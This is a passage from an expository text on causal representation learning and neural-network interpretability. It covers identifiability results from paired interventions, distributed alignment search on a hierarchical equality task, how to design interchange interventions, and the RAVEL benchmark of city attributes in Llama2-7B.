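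The variable e₂ is rejected as a causal variable because its values after an intervention on z₂ depend on z₁, which is how hard the arm was pressing beforehand. If these interventions draw new values of z₂ centred on 4, the new values of e₂ are centred on 4 − 2z₁.

The last step recovers the graph. Intervening on zᵢ changes zⱼ exactly when zᵢ is a direct or indirect cause of zⱼ, again because faithfulness excludes cancellation. The translation matches intervention targets with intervention targets and acts on each variable separately, so it preserves these relations. Brehmer and colleagues then show that the noise variables and the equations also match, and the equations distinguish direct causes from indirect ones.

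### Two ways to lose the result

If an intervention on z₂ changes its equation but leaves some dependence on z₁, the data can't be used to distinguish z₂ from z₂ + z₁. Replacing z₂ with z₂ + z₁, and adding z₁ to both the ordinary equation and the intervention's equation, gives a new model that produces the same pairs. Perfect interventions remove this dependence, but Brehmer and colleagues call them arguably the biggest mismatch between their assumptions and real systems. For example, turning down a lamp usually leaves it connected to the power supply, so its brightness still depends on that supply.

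The result also fails for variables that lie on a circle, such as angles. Suppose z₂ = z₁ + ε₂, where all three are angles, and every intervention draws a new angle uniformly. The difference z₂ − z₁ can then replace z₂ as a variable. After an intervention on z₂, the difference is also uniform, whatever z₁ was, because rotating a uniform distribution on a circle leaves it unchanged. The original model, in which z₁ causes z₂, therefore produces the same pairs as a model whose variables are z₁ and the difference, with no causal link between them.

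A variable made up of two or more numbers raises the same problem, because a plane, unlike the real line, has such a family of rotations. This matters for neural networks, where investigators often look for a variable in a subspace with many dimensions.

### A robot arm and three lights

Brehmer and colleagues first tried to turn the theorem into an algorithm by learning the variables and an explicit causal graph together. Training often got stuck on a graph with some arrows pointing the wrong way. Even when they trained a separate model for each possible graph and kept the best, the typical run found the right graph on only four of six image datasets, and success depended heavily on the random starting point.

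Their second method learns noise encodings first. Only the target's encoding should change, so the algorithm infers the target from the coordinate that differs most between the two images and gives each other coordinate the same value in both, much as Locatello and colleagues do. It then learns functions that turn noise encodings into causal variables whose values after an intervention do not depend on the previous state. These functions represent the causal graph implicitly, and a separate procedure extracts it after training.

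The most elaborate test used CausalCircuit, a set of simulated images of a robot arm above three buttons, each with its own light. Pressing a button brightens its light, and the red light also responds to the green and blue ones. The four latent variables are the arm's position and the three brightness levels. A second dataset had three variables (an object's hue, a spotlight's hue and the spotlight's position) and came in six versions, each with a different causal graph. In the simplest dataset, each observation was two numbers rather than an image.

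The table compares the method with two autoencoders. One trains on the same pairs but assumes that the latent variables do not influence one another, and the other treats all the images as unpaired. The first three score columns give DCI disentanglement, and the last two give the number of wrong arrows in the recovered graph.

| Data | Causal method | Pairs, no causal links | Unpaired | Wrong arrows, causal method | Wrong arrows, no causal links |
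|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0 | 1 |
| Object and spotlight (average of six) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0 | 1.67 |
| CausalCircuit | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0 | 5 |

The autoencoder without causal links identified the intervention targets as accurately as the causal method, with 100 per cent accuracy on CausalCircuit and at least 96 per cent on the other data. Errors in identifying which coordinate had changed therefore do not explain its low disentanglement scores. Such scores are expected from a method that finds coordinates that change one at a time, as noise encodings do, without finding the causal variables.

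The trained causal model also makes it possible to distinguish varying a coordinate alone from intervening on it, two operations that are easy to confuse. When Brehmer and colleagues varied only the learned arm coordinate and decoded the result, the arm moved but the lights did not change. The lights changed along with the arm when they intervened on the same coordinate and let the learned equations run.

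These are favourable conditions. On CausalCircuit, the method worked reliably only when the brightness of the lights was continuous. It struggled when the lights could take only discrete states, a case the theorem does not cover. On simple synthetic data with up to 20 variables, it separated the variables well up to about 10, then did worse. Brehmer and colleagues had in mind pairs taken from video, where an agent acts on the scene between two frames. But real noise changes from frame to frame, and they left open whether the model is a useful approximation there.

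### Interventions on several variables at once

In many systems nobody can intervene on every variable separately. Li and colleagues keep the perfect interventions, the shared noise and the hidden targets, but let an intervention replace any set of variables S. Variables outside S stay fixed if they are not downstream of anything in S, and Li and colleagues call these the non-descendants of S.

Their main theorem describes the coarser model that the pairs can determine. Two latent variables belong to the same block if no intervention separates them, meaning that for every target set, either both are non-descendants or neither is. These blocks are the variables of the coarser model, and one block has an arrow to another if any variable in the first directly causes any variable in the second. The resulting graph has no cycles. The theorem assumes faithfulness, continuous latent distributions,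 and smooth equations and mixing function.

Their example has five latent variables and three target sets. Variable 5 causes variable 3, which causes variable 4.

| Target set | Variables that change | Variables that stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| {3, 4} | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| {4, 5} | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

Variables 1 and 2 stay fixed in every row, and variables 3 and 4 change in every row. Variable 5 stays fixed in two rows and changes in the third. The blocks are therefore {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, with an arrow from {5} to {3, 4}. Variable 5 forms its own block although no intervention targets it alone, and variables 1 and 2 form a block although no intervention targets either. The causal graph, as well as the target sets, therefore determines which interventions isolate a variable.

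A second theorem can extract more from the intersection of all the target sets that leave the same variables fixed. The sets {3} and {3, 4} both leave 1, 2 and 5 fixed, and they share only variable 3. Under either set, the new value of z₃ is independent of the previous state, so the argument from percentiles applies and z₃ can be recovered separately, provided it is a real number. The theorem does not determine how z₃ relates causally to z₄. The set {4, 5} is the only one that leaves just 1 and 2 fixed, and it contains two variables, so it yields nothing further.

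If every variable is sometimes the only target of an intervention, as Brehmer and colleagues assume, each block contains a single variable. This is because at least one of any two variables is not a cause of the other, and intervening on that one changes it while the other stays fixed.

The main theorem seems to need a further condition when interventions always replace the same variables together. Suppose every intervention gives z₂ and z₃ new, independent standard normal values and leaves z₁ unchanged. Rotating the pair (z₂, z₃) by an angle that depends on z₁ does not change the distribution of the new values. Suppose also that, in one model, z₂ and z₃ have an elongated joint distribution before the intervention, and z₁ determines its direction. Undoing that rotation gives a second model in which z₁ has no influence on z₂ and z₃, but which produces exactly the same pairs of observations.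 The coarser graph has an arrow from {1} to {2, 3} only in the first model. Li and colleagues use a rotated normal distribution to show that a variable can be computed from another and still be statistically independent of it, but they discuss the implications only for their second theorem. Overlapping target sets, as in the five-variable example, can rule out such rotations.

### A dataset of pairs or a pair of datasets

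Much of causal representation learning uses interventions without pairs. For example, a biologist who has to destroy a cell to measure it can compare treated cells with untreated ones, but can't observe the same cell in both conditions. Li and colleagues distinguish paired from unpaired data in two respects, and each kind has an advantage.

The advantage of paired data is that they show the joint distribution of x and x̃. Suppose z₂ has a standard normal distribution, and changing z₁ from 1 to −1 either leaves z₂ alone or reverses its sign. In both cases z₂ has the same distribution before and after the change, because the standard normal is symmetric around zero. A single pair is enough to tell the cases apart, since a z₂ of 0.8 stays at 0.8 in the first case and becomes −0.8 in the second.

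Separate datasets have the advantage of known intervention labels. Each dataset comes from a single environment, such as one drug treatment, in which every sample receives the same intervention. The investigator may not know which latent variable the drug acts on, but does know which cells received it. In paired data, the interventions are mixed together and unlabelled. Brehmer and colleagues therefore sort them in the first step of their proof, which is possible only because the before and after states are linked.

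*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), a later paper led by von Kügelgen, shows that latent variables can be recovered from separate datasets up to the same ambiguity, reordering and a separate transformation of each variable. It assumes that the datasets come in pairs, with a pair for every latent variable, and that both datasets in a pair result from interventions on that variable. The learner knows which datasets are paired but not which variable was intervened on. The two interventions must also differ enough that the ratio between the distributions they impose on the variable always rises or always falls. The paper contrasts its pairs of datasets with pairs of views that share the values of some variables, which it describes as counterfactual. Individual observations in its paired datasets do not correspond to each other, and the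 paper names this as one of the main challenges for its proof.

A learner that does not know which individual observations are paired can instead use knowledge of which samples received the same treatment. In interpretability, an investigator who patches a network has both kinds of information, since each patched run belongs to a particular base run and the investigator chose what to overwrite.

### The patched run as the second observation

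Li and colleagues list activation patching among the sources of paired data and refer to interchange intervention training, which trains a network so that its patched runs match a high-level model. The comparison fits the base run and the patched run well, because the patch overwrites its target regardless of what came before, as a perfect intervention should. Activations computed before the patch stay the same, and those that depend on it can change. This follows from the order of computation in the network, whereas the equivalent for video frames would be an assumption.

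The theorem of Brehmer and colleagues does not apply to the addition network as it stands. It requires each latent variable to be a single real number with its own noise, but the partial sum P takes whole-number values and has no noise. The activations that may carry P also form a vector rather than a single number. A patch can create a state that no input produces, and the theorem's mixing function would have to cover such states too.

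The two settings also differ in what is unknown. The learner in Brehmer and colleagues' setting has to infer the intervention's target from pixels. The investigator of a network already knows the target of each run, but this does not help establish whether the overwritten activations carry P.

### Interventions on recovered blocks

Interpretability researchers usually intervene on groups of activations, and several of the theorems recover latent variables only in blocks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) examines whether an intervention on a block keeps its meaning if the coordinates inside the block are undetermined.

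Zaghw and colleagues start from a representation whose coordinates fall into fixed blocks, and a high-level model with one concept per block. Each concept is a function of its own block only. Setting a whole block to some value must affect the concepts in the same way as setting that block's concept to the corresponding value in the high-level model. They call this a constructive causal abstraction, and they ask which invertible changes of coordinates preserve every such abstraction.

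A change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it consists of an invertible change inside each block, followed by a reordering that keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Block-identifiability leaves exactly this sort of freedom, which is harmless as long as the investigator intervenes on complete blocks. For instance, when Pîslar and colleagues copied a 256-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 small, the choice of axes inside the subspace made no difference, but it would have mattered if they had copied only half of the subspace's coordinates.

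The smallest example of a harmful change has two coordinates, X₁ and X₂, each equal to 0 or 1. Each is its own block and its own concept. The new coordinates are Y₁ = X₁ ⊕ X₂ and Y₂ = X₂, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 otherwise. This change is invertible, because X₁ = Y₁ ⊕ Y₂. The table shows the effect of intervening to set X₁ to 0, for two starting points.

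| Starting (X₁, X₂) | Starting (Y₁, Y₂) | (X₁, X₂) after setting X₁ to 0 | (Y₁, Y₂) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the old coordinates, the intervention sets X₁ to the same value in both rows. In the new ones, it copies the current value of Y₂ into Y₁, giving 0 in the first row and 1 in the second, so it no longer sets a coordinate to a constant. The first concept now depends on both coordinates, so it has no block of its own. The translated model still makes all the right predictions about the translated interventions, but it has lost the one-to-one link between concepts and places in the representation that an investigator needs to edit a concept.

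The noise encodings of the arm and the light have the same defect. Setting the brightness z₂ to 4 requires setting e₂ to 4 − 2z₁, which differs for every value of z₁.

A change that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four binary coordinates in the blocks {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}, where the concepts are X₁ ⊕ X₂ and X₃ ⊕ X₄. Replacing X₁ with X₁ ⊕ X₃ and X₂ with X₂ ⊕ X₃ mixes the blocks, but the first concept stays the same because the two X₃ terms cancel. The fit of one high-level model to a set of blocks is therefore weaker evidence for those blocks than it seems.

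A block can also contain more information than its concept uses, in which case many block values correspond to one concept value. Setting the concept then requires choosing among those block values, and the high-level model does not specify which to use. In an experiment with synthetic data, Zaghw and colleagues chose the block value closest to the current one. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, each with two blocks of two coordinates, and kept the five that reconstructed the data accurately, the reference and four others. They then edited a concept in the reference model and carried the edit over to the other four with a map fitted block by block. The decoded results had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012 relative to the exact answer, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction.

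The experiment used labelled examples to find out which block held which concept, and the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the process that generated the data. The theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, so it covers the step after identification. Zaghw and colleagues leave open how to find the right blocks in a real network.

The learner sees a pair of observations, one from before an intervention and one from after, but does not know which variable was the target. The target and everything downstream of it change between the two observations, while the other variables and all the noise except the target's stay fixed. If every variable is sometimes the only target of a perfect intervention, the learner can recover the variables and their causal graph up to reordering and an invertible transformation of each variable. If interventions replace several variables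 at once, the pairs may determine only blocks of variables and the arrows between them.

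## Interchange interventions on an equality task

In the theorems about unknown interventions, the learner has to work out both the hidden variables and which of them changed. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead wrote down the variables they expected a network to use, chose which one to change, and searched the network's activations for that variable. Researchers have since applied their method, distributed alignment search, to many language models.

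### The task and the hypothesis

Psychologists use the hierarchical equality task to study reasoning about relations. The input is a row of four objects, forming a left pair and a right pair. The correct answer is True if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and False otherwise. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False.

Each object is a vector of random numbers. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers, each as wide as the four vectors combined, on 1.92 million examples. The trained network was correct on every test example, including examples made of vectors that were not in the training data.

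The high-level model has two intermediate variables, the left relation and the right relation, each of which is either equal or unequal. The output is True if the two relations match. One alternative model computes only the left relation as an intermediate step. Another stores only the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. All three models solve the task perfectly.

The high-level model supplies the expected output for each intervention. In the base input (A, A, B, C), the left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so the answer is False. In the source input (D, E, G, G), the left pair is unequal. If the source's left relation replaces the base's, both relations are "unequal" and the answer should become True.

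Geiger and colleagues sampled 640,000 such combinations for the search and 19,200 for testing. For the model with two variables, they replaced either one relation with its value from one source or both relations with values from two different sources.

### Rotating, swapping and rotating back

Copying individual neurons can fail even when a network does contain the variable. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and should answer True only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons are

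h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Copying the first input's value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should change the answer to True.

| State | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
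| Base with neuron h₁ copied | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate copied | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Copying h₁ fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the state back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂, and copying the first of these has the predicted effect. This copy changes both neurons but only one rotated coordinate.

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation, so distributed alignment search learns it:

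1. Run the network on the base and source inputs and record the activations of one layer.
2. Multiply each set of activations by a rotation matrix R.
3. In the rotated base state, replace the coordinates assigned to the chosen variable with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
5. Compare the output with the one the high-level model predicts, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the error.

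The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed throughout. When both relations come from sources, the new state of the layer is

h* = R⁻¹[Π₀Rh(b) + Π₁Rh(s₁) + Π₂Rh(s₂)].

Here h(b), h(s₁) and h(s₂) are the layer's activations on the base and the two sources. Π₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the left relation and sets the rest to zero, Π₂ does the same for the right relation, and Π₀ keeps the remaining coordinates.

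The investigator still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. A follow-up, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), replaces the fixed number of coordinates with a learned one. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value comes from the source, and training moves the boundaries between the coordinates assigned to different variables.

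### What the search found

The table gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy for each high-level model, across networks with 16 or 32 neurons per layer. The last two columns give the accuracy in layer 1 without a free rotation. "Block of neurons" is the best result among groups of neighbouring neurons, and "nearest neurons" replaces each axis of the learned rotation with a single neuron.

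| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Block of neurons | Nearest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left relation only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Chance is 0.50, so the first layer fits the model with two relations, but only in rotated coordinates. The left relation alone scores almost as well, as expected, because a network that represents both relations also represents the left one. By layer 3, none of the models fits, probably because the network has already combined the relations into an answer, and an answer of True is the same whether the pairs were both equal or both unequal.

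In the network with 16 neurons per layer, the perfect score came with eight coordinates per relation, which used up the whole layer and left no coordinates for Π₀. One coordinate per relation gave 0.88 and two gave 0.97. The scores are also the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. Overfitting is unlikely to explain them, though, because a rotation in 32 dimensions has only 496 free angles and the search used 640,000 examples.

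A subspace can pass the test and still encode information beyond the variable. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the subspace for the left relation, looking for the identity of the first object. They got scores of 0.50 or 0.51 and concluded that the network encodes the relation itself and does not merely store the objects.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older Google language model. The researchers had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A high-level model with one variable for the relation between the words and another for negation scored 1.00 in layer 9. However, a second rotation inside the subspace for the word relation found the identity of a word with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The subspace stored the two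 words rather than a representation of their relation. The original test could not detect this because copying both words also copies their relation.

Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks that answered at chance. The search failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They present the experiment as a check that the search cannot create new behaviour from random structure. The higher accuracy in large networks is also a reason for caution, because a network that answers at chance does not carry out the algorithm, however well a patch can steer it.

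Low scores are not conclusive either. In layer 3, the best block of neurons scored 0.57 for the left relation, while the learned rotation scored only 0.50. A rotation can reorder neurons, so the best possible rotation should do at least as well as the best block. Gradient descent probably did not find it.

Sometimes no rotation works. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. A network with a 48-number state repeated 95 per cent of sequences exactly, but the search for a separate subspace for each position scored 0.00. The network stored symbols at different magnitudes in overlapping directions. An intervention designed for this arrangement succeeded 83 per cent of the time.

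### Which pairs can test a hypothesis

A score also depends on which base and source inputs are paired. Suppose the investigator takes the source activations that are supposed to encode the left relation and copies them into the base (A, A, B, C), whose answer without the patch is False. The table compares the expected output with the outputs of three wrong patches: one that has no effect, one that copies the source's whole state, and one that copies the right relation instead of the left.

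| Source | Expected output | No effect | Whole state | Right relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (D, D, E, G) | False | False | False | False |
| (D, D, E, E) | False | False | True | True |
| (D, E, G, H) | True | False | True | False |
| (D, E, G, G) | True | False | False | True |

The sources (D, D, E, G) and (D, D, E, E) have an equal left pair, like the base, so the correct patch should leave the answer at False. A patch that has no effect also leaves it at False, so no number of such base-source pairs can show that the copied activations carry the left relation. They can still show that a patch carries something else, as (D, D, E, E) does for two of the wrong patches.

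Each wrong patch gives the expected output for two of the four sources, so all three score 50 per cent if the four kinds of source are equally common. Only a patch that gets every row right has copied the left relation and nothing else that affects the output. A patch that copies the wrong relation still gives the expected output for (D, E, G, G), even though that output differs from the answers to both inputs.

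The sampler has to create equal pairs on purpose, because two vectors of random numbers are practically never equal. If the investigator drew all four objects independently, both pairs would be unequal in every input, the expected output would always be True, and a patch with no effect would score 100 per cent. Geiger and colleagues balanced their datasets between the two answers, and they state that the method requires being able to sample base and source inputs that differ in the variable's value.

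Some methods deliberately use pairs that agree on the variable. Geiger and colleagues' later *Causal Abstraction* describes causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from sources that give the variable the same value. If the network still performs well, the differences between those sources did not matter. This tests whether the hypothesis has left anything out, but never sets the variable to a new value.

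When a task has more than two possible outputs, a single pair can show how a patch failed. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, gave language models prompts containing a few solved examples and a new question. The source prompts used the labels "true" and "false", and the base prompts replaced them with unrelated labels such as "cat" and "dog". When the source's answer was "true", they chose a base whose answer was "dog". If the patch transfers the answer but the labels still come from the base prompt, the output should be "cat", which neither prompt produces by itself.

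In Google's Gemma-7B, patching layers 1 to 17 mostly left the output at "dog". Patching layers 18 to 20 gave the predicted output at least 70 per cent of the time for nearly all choices of labels. Patching later layers increasingly produced "true", the source's own word. The three outputs distinguish patches that have no effect, patches that succeed and patches that copy too much. On the equality task, the same failures could only appear as True or False.

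Csordás and colleagues chose the output they wanted first, then built the input pair to match. To get "b d a c" by replacing positions 1 and 3 of the base with those of the source, the base might be "X d Y c" and the source "b 4 a 1". The output is correct only if the patch combines the right symbols from both runs.

Testing rival hypotheses requires input pairs for which they predict different outputs. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose a pronoun for a person mentioned earlier, such as a technician. A model might retrieve the pronoun the text gave the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or use the one stereotypically associated with the job. If the source text calls the technician "she" and mentions nobody else, retrieval and recency both predict "she", while the stereotype predicts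 "he". Trinley and colleagues built three such datasets, each distinguishing one mechanism from the other two.

They warn that two mechanisms can both score well on mixed pairs simply because they predict the same pronoun. In Gemma-2-9B, retrieval scored 1.00 on mixed pairs but no more than 0.60 on any of the three special datasets. A weighted combination of all three mechanisms accounted for 91 to 99.5 per cent of the behaviour of the models they studied, which no single mechanism explained.

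### What the investigator knows

In the equality experiment, the investigator knows both relations for every input and which relation each intervention is meant to change. The investigator does not know the rotation, which determines where in the layer each relation is represented.

The learner studied by Brehmer and colleagues can rely on the rule that an intervention changes only the target's noise encoding. A similar rule cannot help find the rotation R here, because step 3 of the method ensures that, for any R, the patched state differs from the base state only in the coordinates that the investigator swapped. For example, copying neuron h₁ in the tiny network changed exactly one coordinate, but it was the wrong one. All the evidence about R comes from comparing outputs with the high-level model's predictions. The search is therefore closer to supervised learning, with the high-level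 model's predictions as labels, than to learning from unlabelled pairs.

Even perfect agreement on the outputs cannot determine the axes inside a subspace. Let B be a rotation that turns the coordinates within each variable's subspace but never mixes subspaces. Then B⁻¹ΠⱼB = Πⱼ for every j, and so

(BR)⁻¹Πⱼ(BR) = R⁻¹ΠⱼR.

Using BR instead of R therefore gives the same patched state and the same score. Block-identifiable variables have a similar ambiguity, but a theorem guarantees that every model that fits the data has the same blocks. Distributed alignment search has no such theorem, and a different subspace might score equally well.

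### A regularity or a counterfactual

Researchers disagree about what kind of evidence the patched runs provide. Joshi and colleagues write that distributed alignment search tests "a distributional invariance across input pairs". The accuracy is an average over the pairs the investigator sampled.

They give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is what the model would have output if its layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". They object, as they do to patching in general, that the investigator lacks the structural causal model needed to answer this question.

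Tao and colleagues take the opposite view, because a researcher can run the same network on the same input under any number of interventions, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. They add that because the network is deterministic, the results of interventions are enough to support counterfactual statements.

Suppose half of all base inputs in the equality task have an equal right pair. Setting the left relation to "equal" then gives True in half of the runs, and so does setting it to "unequal". The average effect is zero, although switching the left relation reverses the answer for every input. Someone comparing only group averages, as in a clinical trial, could not distinguish the left relation from a variable with no influence. Interchange intervention accuracy does distinguish them, because it compares each patched output with the prediction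 for that base input.

Tao and colleagues seem to be right about the individual run. A deterministic network has no noise to infer and its own equations are the structural model, so rerunning it with the Colosseum activations answers the question about the Eiffel Tower prompt. If a language model picks its words at random, however, the random draws are part of the noise and must stay the same in both runs. Tao and colleagues avoided random draws by always taking the most probable word.

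Joshi and colleagues' description fits the conclusion that investigators usually want to draw, such as "This subspace carries the left relation", which is a claim about all inputs. A score of 0.97 summarises only the tested pairs. In small cases, investigators can test every combination. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues built an equality network by hand for three shapes, which allow 81 inputs. They checked all 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for each relation, and all 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. A complete check is impossible when objects are made of arbitrary real numbers, so extending the result from the tested pairs to the rest is an ordinary generalisation that may fail.

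The wording of published claims often hides this step. Joshi and colleagues used language models, with some human checking, to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Papers commonly reported a patching result as showing what a component "encodes".

### Counterfactuals about the world

A patched run shows what the network would have output if its internal state had been different, but people often want to know how a change in the world would have affected the output. *Causal Abstraction* discusses CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews for measuring how the quality of the food, service, ambience and noise level affects the rating that a classifier predicts. In its causal model, the meal influences the review, the review determines the activations, and the activations determine the predicted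 rating.

The rating a classifier would have predicted for one diner's review if the food had been bad depends on what that diner would have written, and therefore on mood, habits and everything else that shaped the original text. Nobody can rerun the dinner with these held fixed. Copying a "bad food" subspace from another review does not solve this problem, because the patch acts after the review is written. A disappointed diner might also have complained more about the service, and the patched run would not reflect that. The patch gives the right answer only if it has the same effect on the predicted rating as the activation changes that worse food would have caused.

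On the equality task this gap almost disappears, because the investigator makes the inputs. Changing the input from (A, A, B, C) to (A, D, B, C) makes the left pair unequal, so the correct answer becomes True, which is also the expected answer in the patched run. The edit has to introduce a particular object, D, whereas the high-level intervention specifies only that the pair is unequal. The edit and the intervention agree as long as the network's answer does not depend on which unequal objects are in the pair.

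The patched run keeps the base run's input, weights and other coordinates in the layer, so only the swapped coordinates and whatever depends on them can change. The base and source inputs need not share anything. The investigator chooses the target variable in the high-level model and can observe every activation, but has to use the network's outputs to search for the variable's location. The search finds a subspace that behaves like the variable on the tested pairs. It does not determine the axes within that subspace, and other subspaces may behave the same way.

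## City prompts that change several attributes at once

In the equality task, an investigator can change a single relation by replacing one object, but prompts about facts allow much less control. To change the country in a prompt about Paris, the investigator has to name another city, and replacing "Paris" with "Tokyo" also changes the continent, language, time zone and coordinates. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this problem. It measures how well a method can find a part of a language model's activations that carries one attribute of an entity and none of the others.

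RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The main experiments used Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta.

### What replacing a city changes inside the network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has one vector of activations per token, and in models like Llama this vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones. If two prompts have the same wording up to the name of the city, their activations can therefore differ only from the name onward.

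Replacing the city is an intervention on the input with a known target, the city's name. Its targets among the network's internal variables are unknown. Suppose, as a simplification, that each attribute adds its own vector to the activations at the name. The difference between the runs is then

h(Tokyo) − h(Paris) = Δcountry + Δcontinent + Δlanguage + Δrest,

where the last term covers everything else that differs between the cities, such as their size and the spelling of their names. The investigator can measure the left side exactly, but many different sets of vectors on the right add up to it. Measuring more pairs does not help if the same attributes always change together, because only their sum ever appears.

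### Two tests for one attribute

Changing the city in a prompt changes several attributes at once, so Huang and colleagues ask the model different questions about the same city. To test a subspace proposed to encode the continent, they copy its values from the source run into the base run at the last token of the city's name. The answer should change to the source city's continent if the base prompt is about the continent, and stay the same if it is about anything else.

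| Base prompt | Source prompt | Expected | Patch with no effect | Whole vector copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Tokyo is a large city | Asia | Europe | Asia |
| People in Paris speak | Tokyo is a large city | French | French | Japanese |

A patch with no effect fails only on the continent, and a patch that copies the whole vector fails only on the language. The cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute where the answer changes as expected. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays correct, averaged over those attributes. The benchmark's overall score is the mean of the two.

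Both tests can use the same two cities, so the benchmark does not need cities that differ in only one attribute. It does need the correct value of every attribute. Some source prompts are written to elicit an attribute, but others are Wikipedia sentences that merely mention the city. In the table, the source run never produces "Asia", so the expected answer has to come from a list of facts. The test can succeed only if the vector at the city's name encodes the continent even when the prompt does not elicit it.

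For the experiments on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept the 800 cities and 90 prompt templates on which the model was most accurate. The model answered 97.1 per cent of the resulting prompts correctly. They split the data in two ways, to test each method on new cities in familiar templates and on familiar cities in new templates.

### Moving an attribute and leaving the rest alone

Ordinary distributed alignment search trains a subspace only to change the chosen attribute. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also trains the subspace to leave the other attributes unchanged. They compared both with several other methods. The table gives average scores over the six city attributes, for cities not used in training.

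| Method | Cause | Isolation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Subspace used by a linear probe | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| Selected neurons | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task alignment search | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from the activations.

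An overall score near 50 can be misleading. If the two cities always had different attributes, a patch with no effect would score about 0 for Cause and 100 for isolation, or about 50 overall. The sparse autoencoder scored barely higher, at 52.8, and its isolation score was high mostly because it rarely changed anything. For language, it changed the answer as expected on only 5 per cent of prompts.

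Multi-task training greatly improved isolation but lowered the Cause score for every city attribute. The next table shows the three attributes that later benchmarks kept.

| Attribute | Cause, ordinary search | Isolation, ordinary search | Cause, multi-task | Isolation, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |

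On familiar cities in new templates, the multi-task subspace for language isolated that attribute well (90.3) but changed the language as expected on only 20 per cent of prompts. There was a similar trade-off with subspace size, as copying more dimensions generally raised the Cause score but lowered isolation.

Averaging also hides failures on particular pairs of attributes. A patch for language that always changed the country but never the other four attributes would still score 80 for isolation. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at each pair separately. Country and language were hard to separate even with multi-task training, as were latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. The same pairs were difficult for all five methods trained with labels, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model's representations rather than from one method's training.

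Part of the overlap comes from how the answers are written. Patching the subspace that the ordinary search found for continent also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. Most time zones in the dataset begin with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so a patch that changes the first word of such an answer changes both attributes.

### Later scores and a random baseline

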